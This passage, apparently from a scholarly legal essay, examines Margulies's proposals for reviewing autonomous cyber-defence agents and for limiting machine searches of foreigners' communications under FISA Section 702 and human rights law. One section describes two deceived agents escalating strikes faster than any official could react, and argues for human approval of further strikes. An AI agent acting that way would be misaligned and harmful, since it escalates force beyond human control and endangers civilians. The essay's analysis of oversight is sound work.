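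**Review** is the most convincing of the four. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must already review new weapons, but a weapon passes if it has any lawful use, and the duty does not cover countermeasures. Margulies wants reviewers who are independent of the chain of command to assess how agents perform in the field, with help from civilian engineers. Designers would have to act on the findings. Reviewers could also ask whether the state should be using the agent at all, which investigators in an ordinary war crimes case have no reason to ask about soldiers.

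### Can an agent judge its own response?

Even with all four precautions, an agent would struggle to calibrate its response. Margulies wants the response to correspond to the attack's scale, scope, duration and importance, but an agent that responds within seconds cannot know how long the attack will last. It could start with a small response and adjust it as the attack develops, which is safer than delivering the whole response at once.

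The need for speed also justifies less autonomous action than Margulies allows. Arcadia needs an agent that can block the attack on its grid at once, perhaps by disabling the machines it comes from. But a strike on Ruritania's defence plants can usually wait until people have checked who was responsible. Most countermeasures can wait too, since a government is unlikely to change its policy within seconds. Predicting whether it will change its policy at all takes political judgment. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines the use of AI in decisions to resort to force in light of the just war principle that force must have a reasonable prospect of success. An agent trained on network traffic has little basis for judging that prospect.

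Deference makes a wrong judgment more dangerous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys examines risks that include false alarms, deliberate deception and competing algorithms that drive each other into catastrophe. A state has no legal right to retaliate against a lawful countermeasure. But if a third party tricks Arcadia and Ruritania into blaming each other, each will think it is the victim and claim the margin. Two agents could then exchange twenty responses before anyone in either government had read the first alert. If each response is 10% larger than the one before, the tenth will be about 2.6 times the size of the original attack, and the twentieth about 6.7 times.

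Margulies hopes his limits will keep such disputes from escalating, but they apply to one response at a time. A state could reduce the danger by letting its agent strike back once and requiring a person to approve any further strikes. The agent could keep blocking the attack in the meantime, so Arcadia would lose little of the speed it needs to protect its grid.

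## When may intelligence agencies let machines search foreigners' communications?

The reconnaissance that Margulies wants before a cyber operation depends on intelligence. Agencies intercept far more messages than their staff could read, so software does most of the searching. The public learned the extent of this searching in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of its documents. Milanovic, a scholar of human rights treaties, notes that the disclosures especially hurt US foreign policy when they showed that the United States and some partners had spied on the leaders of Germany, Mexico, Brazil and Indonesia.

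Much of the argument since then has been about Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. An analyst chooses an email address or phone number that the target uses, and US companies must hand over the messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's rules once a year, but not the individual targets. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the agencies use Section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year and that, by the government's account, it contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

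Surveillance under Section 702 starts with a known target. Software can also scan the messages of people nobody yet suspects and pick out those who resemble known plotters. This raises harder questions about the use of machines, because the software selects the suspects.

### Do foreigners abroad have a right to privacy?

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States joined in 1992, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. But each state promises the Covenant's rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The US government has long read this as requiring both conditions, so a Brazilian in Brazil would have no claim against the NSA. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, holds that it also protects people whom a state controls abroad. In 1981 the Committee held Uruguay responsible for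 kidnapping a trade unionist in Buenos Aires.

In *The NSA in Global Perspective* (2014), Margulies rejected his own government's reading of the Covenant. Physical control is a poor test for surveillance, since an agency can copy someone's entire correspondence without any officer going near them. He proposed that "virtual control" should be enough, so a state that controls a person's communications would have to respect their Covenant rights wherever they are.

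The test would cover most of what Snowden revealed, but "control" poorly describes reading a message that the agency cannot alter or stop. Milanovic avoids this problem by arguing that a state's duty not to violate rights has no territorial limit, so nobody needs to prove control. The European Court of Human Rights avoided it differently in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023). The applicants lived outside Britain, but the court held that any interference with their privacy took place where British agencies intercepted and searched the messages. That approach covers searches at home but might miss an agency's search of a server abroad, which virtual control would cover.

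Margulies accepted that the Covenant applies, but argued that it gives states considerable leeway in fighting terrorism. In *The NSA Meets International Law* (2014), a summary for Lawfare, he wrote that European courts had upheld programmes with "striking similarities" to US practice. In one such ruling, in 2006, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint about a German law that let intelligence officers search international communications for keywords. Margulies also counted the surveillance court's role in the United States' favour.

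The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw the surveillance court differently. In *Unnecessary and Disproportionate* (Greene and Rodriguez, 2014), it tested the NSA's programmes against principles that civil society groups had drafted. In a summary carried by Common Dreams (2014), it concluded that the surveillance lacked "legality" because a secret court had developed a body of secret law. This objection addresses the weakest part of Margulies's argument. A judge's approval is a real check on an agency, but people cannot know what the law allows if they cannot read the rulings. Congress partly met the complaint in 2015 by requiring the government to publish significant rulings where practicable.

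Other critics think that deference leaves foreigners with almost no protection. Lubin (2018), in *We Only Spy on Foreigners*, calls the universal right to privacy a myth, because states routinely protect people abroad less than people at home. *Extraterritorial Algorithmic Surveillance and the Incapacitation of International Human Rights Law* (2019) blames Western agencies for persistent violations abroad, and Western courts for failing to intervene. A joint submission to the United Nations, published by Human Rights Watch (2014), shows how easily foreigners are left out of the discussion by quoting a US pledge to collect information "about our citizens" only in accordance with US law and international obligations.

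Lubin's evidence shows that deference needs limits, though it doesn't settle what the law requires, since a practice can be common and still illegal. Margulies's own reasons for deference provide one limit. Those reasons concern terrorism, while Section 702 also allows collection that bears on US foreign affairs in general. The Century Foundation mentions reported spying on UNICEF and Doctors Without Borders. An argument about terrorism would not justify reading such a group's communications unless an agency had a specific reason to connect the group with a threat.

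In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* that states have wide discretion to decide whether they need bulk interception, but much less over how they run it. Britain lost because, among other failings, nobody independent of the government had authorised the interception.

### Does a scan invade privacy if nobody reads the message?

In *Surveillance By Algorithm*, Margulies (2016) places himself between two camps. The "state-centric" camp denies that the Covenant applies abroad and says that a machine cannot intrude on anyone. It compares a computer reading an email to a dog that sees someone step out of the shower. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made a similar argument in the *Washington Post* in 2005, writing that a computer "is not a sentient being" and that its sifting keeps humans from reading most private data.

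The critics consider access by machines as invasive as access by humans, and want the same legal protection for foreigners abroad as for people at home. Privacy International's *Computers vs Humans* cites a leaked NSA presentation that divides the development of suspect lists into four phases, and says the agency had to justify its analysis only in the last phase, before a person looked at the results. By then the software had determined which people an analyst would see.

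Margulies agrees with the critics that machine access can cause harm, and he names two kinds. *Ontological* harm is the loss of spontaneity people suffer when they know software may be examining what they write. For example, a student in Lyon might delete a question to her brother about a bombing in the news because the wrong words could attract attention. *Consequential* harm comes from errors that machines compound in databases such as no-fly lists. If software confuses the student with someone else, an airline may refuse to let her board, and another database may then record the refusal as a reason for suspicion.

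Consequential harm is a better reason for regulating a scan than loss of spontaneity. People lose spontaneity only if they know or suspect that a scan is taking place, so an agency could claim to reduce that loss by keeping its programmes secret. A wrong entry on a no-fly list harms the student even if she has never heard of the NSA. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a related point in a 2014 essay, also called "Surveillance by Algorithm". He argued that people don't mind a dog seeing them undressed because the dog can't pass anything on, whereas a computer can store what it finds and influence what other people do.

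*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, proposes a different threshold for Section 702, judging automated actions by "human observability", which roughly means whether a person can see the result. Under this test, an agency could automatically discard irrelevant messages without every deletion counting as a search. But the test works poorly when one program flags a traveller, another refuses the visa, and no official ever sees the message that triggered the flag.

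In *Big Brother Watch*, the court held that the right to privacy applies from the moment of interception, and that the intrusion becomes more serious as software filters the messages, analysts read them and the agency keeps them. Margulies takes a similar position, in that he thinks machine access matters legally but does not demand the same protection at every stage.

### The Schrems ruling

Margulies published the article soon after the European Union's highest court, in his view, sided with the critics. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. In October 2015 the court annulled Safe Harbour, the arrangement that let companies make such transfers. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

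A court normally weighs an interference with privacy against the reasons for it, and can defer to the government on how serious a threat is. But it does no weighing once it decides that a law violates the essence of a right. Margulies argues that the ruling went too far because human rights law gives states a measure of deference in confronting groups such as ISIS, an idea he later relied on for cyber defence. He adds that deference is especially appropriate for surveillance abroad, since the UN Security Council has urged states to deny terrorists safe havens.

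Margulies's criticism of the court's method is reasonable, because if general access can never be justified, it makes no difference whether an agency deletes everything irrelevant within a second or keeps it for ten years. But the ruling rested on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, while the deference he has in mind comes largely from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a different treaty. The Security Council's resolutions also give his argument only limited support, because a duty to deny terrorists a refuge does not establish how many other people's messages a state may scan.

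Murphy (2017) describes a "cross-fertilisation" between the two courts, and discusses the human rights court's judgment in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) as part of it. That judgment required secret surveillance to be strictly necessary, a less deferential approach than in the case law Margulies had cited two years earlier.

### Three conditions for a machine search

Margulies accepts that deference cannot be absolute. He would allow machine searches abroad if they are tailored to compelling state purposes, scientifically validated and subject to independent review.

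Stopping a bombing is clearly a compelling purpose, and gaining an advantage in trade talks probably is not. The search must also fit the purpose. An agency looking for people who sell detonators to one armed group would struggle to justify scanning every message in a country for criticism of that country's government.

Validation is the most original of the three conditions, and a calculation with invented figures shows why agencies need it. Suppose a tool scans 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to plotters. It catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each flag would need almost 17,000 hours to check them all.

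An agency could truthfully call this tool 99% accurate, but a program that flagged nobody would be 99.999% accurate, because it would be wrong about only 100 accounts in 10 million. A useful validation would therefore have to include how many flags are right and how many plotters the tool misses. For half the flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000, a thousandfold improvement.

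SCL's *Algorithmic Surveillance* cites Schneier for the general point that searching for patterns is error-prone because terrorist attacks are so rare. It adds that false alarms can badly harm the people they single out and waste resources that traditional investigation could use. This is a strong objection to using such a tool alone, but a weaker one if the tool is only a first filter. Running the flagged accounts through a different test of equal accuracy would leave about 98 plotters among 1,100 people, provided that the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Often their mistakes would be related. For example, both tests would probably flag a journalist who interviews militants.

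The rarity of plotters also makes validation difficult. An agency can estimate its false alarms by investigating a sample of the people it flagged. But to find out whom it missed, it would have to investigate people the tool had cleared, and in this example only one of those 9.9 million people is a plotter. Agencies can test a tool on past plotters instead, but future plotters may behave differently. The condition is therefore much more useful for detecting a tool that flags too many people than for proving that a tool catches the right ones.

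That leaves independent review, which must come from outside the team that runs the search. Margulies has since written about two possible sources of it. *Searching for Federal Judicial Power* (2017) is about the surveillance court's place under Article III of the US Constitution, which sets out the powers of federal judges. *Searching for Accountability Under FISA* (2021) is about the "internal separation of powers", meaning checks that one part of the executive branch places on another.

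The case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, shows why court oversight may not be enough. The surveillance court approved four FBI applications to monitor Page. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. The judges had heard only the government's side, but the inspector general could compare the applications with the FBI's files. That check came years after the surveillance began, however, and Page was an American whose case interested powerful politicians. A foreigner whom software has wrongly flagged will probably never know. To check machine searches, reviewers would need the error figures and a sample of the flagged accounts, because they could not learn from an agency's written rules how often the tool is wrong.

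### Section 702 and data transfers in late 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026 but did not lapse until June. Democrats had opposed extending it after President Trump selected Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026). But collection has continued, because the law allows it until the court's last annual approval ends. That date is 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

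Supporters want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, plans to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to renew it now because he expects "a very different 702" if renewal waits until next year. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms, and have long sought a warrant requirement. A warrant requirement would protect Americans whose messages the agencies collect along with a target's, but it would do little for the foreigners they communicate with and would not require any testing of the software that searches those foreigners' messages.

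Europeans have gained more from the pressure on data transfers. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down a second arrangement, Privacy Shield, again because of US surveillance law and the lack of judicial remedies. The Biden administration responded in 2022 with an executive order that limits electronic surveillance to listed objectives, requires it to be necessary and proportionate, and creates a Data Protection Review Court for complaints from abroad. These rules resemble Margulies's first and third conditions, but the proportionality test does not require agencies to measure how often their software is wrong.

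The European Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, on that basis in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had objected that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The judges held that later review by a court could be enough, which is closer to Margulies's view than the 2015 ruling was. Latombe has appealed.

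Independent review is now the framework's most doubtful part. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework against companies, without cause. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by noyb, the campaign group that Schrems chairs, argues that the whole structure has collapsed. In *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, Duball (2026) quotes a Commission official who replied that the ruling chiefly concerns the commercial side, not government access to data. The official is right, and noyb is hardly neutral, since Schrems is preparing a new legal challenge to the framework. But noyb also points out that the Data Protection Review Court is part of the Justice Department and that its independence depends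 on an executive order, which Trump could change at any moment.
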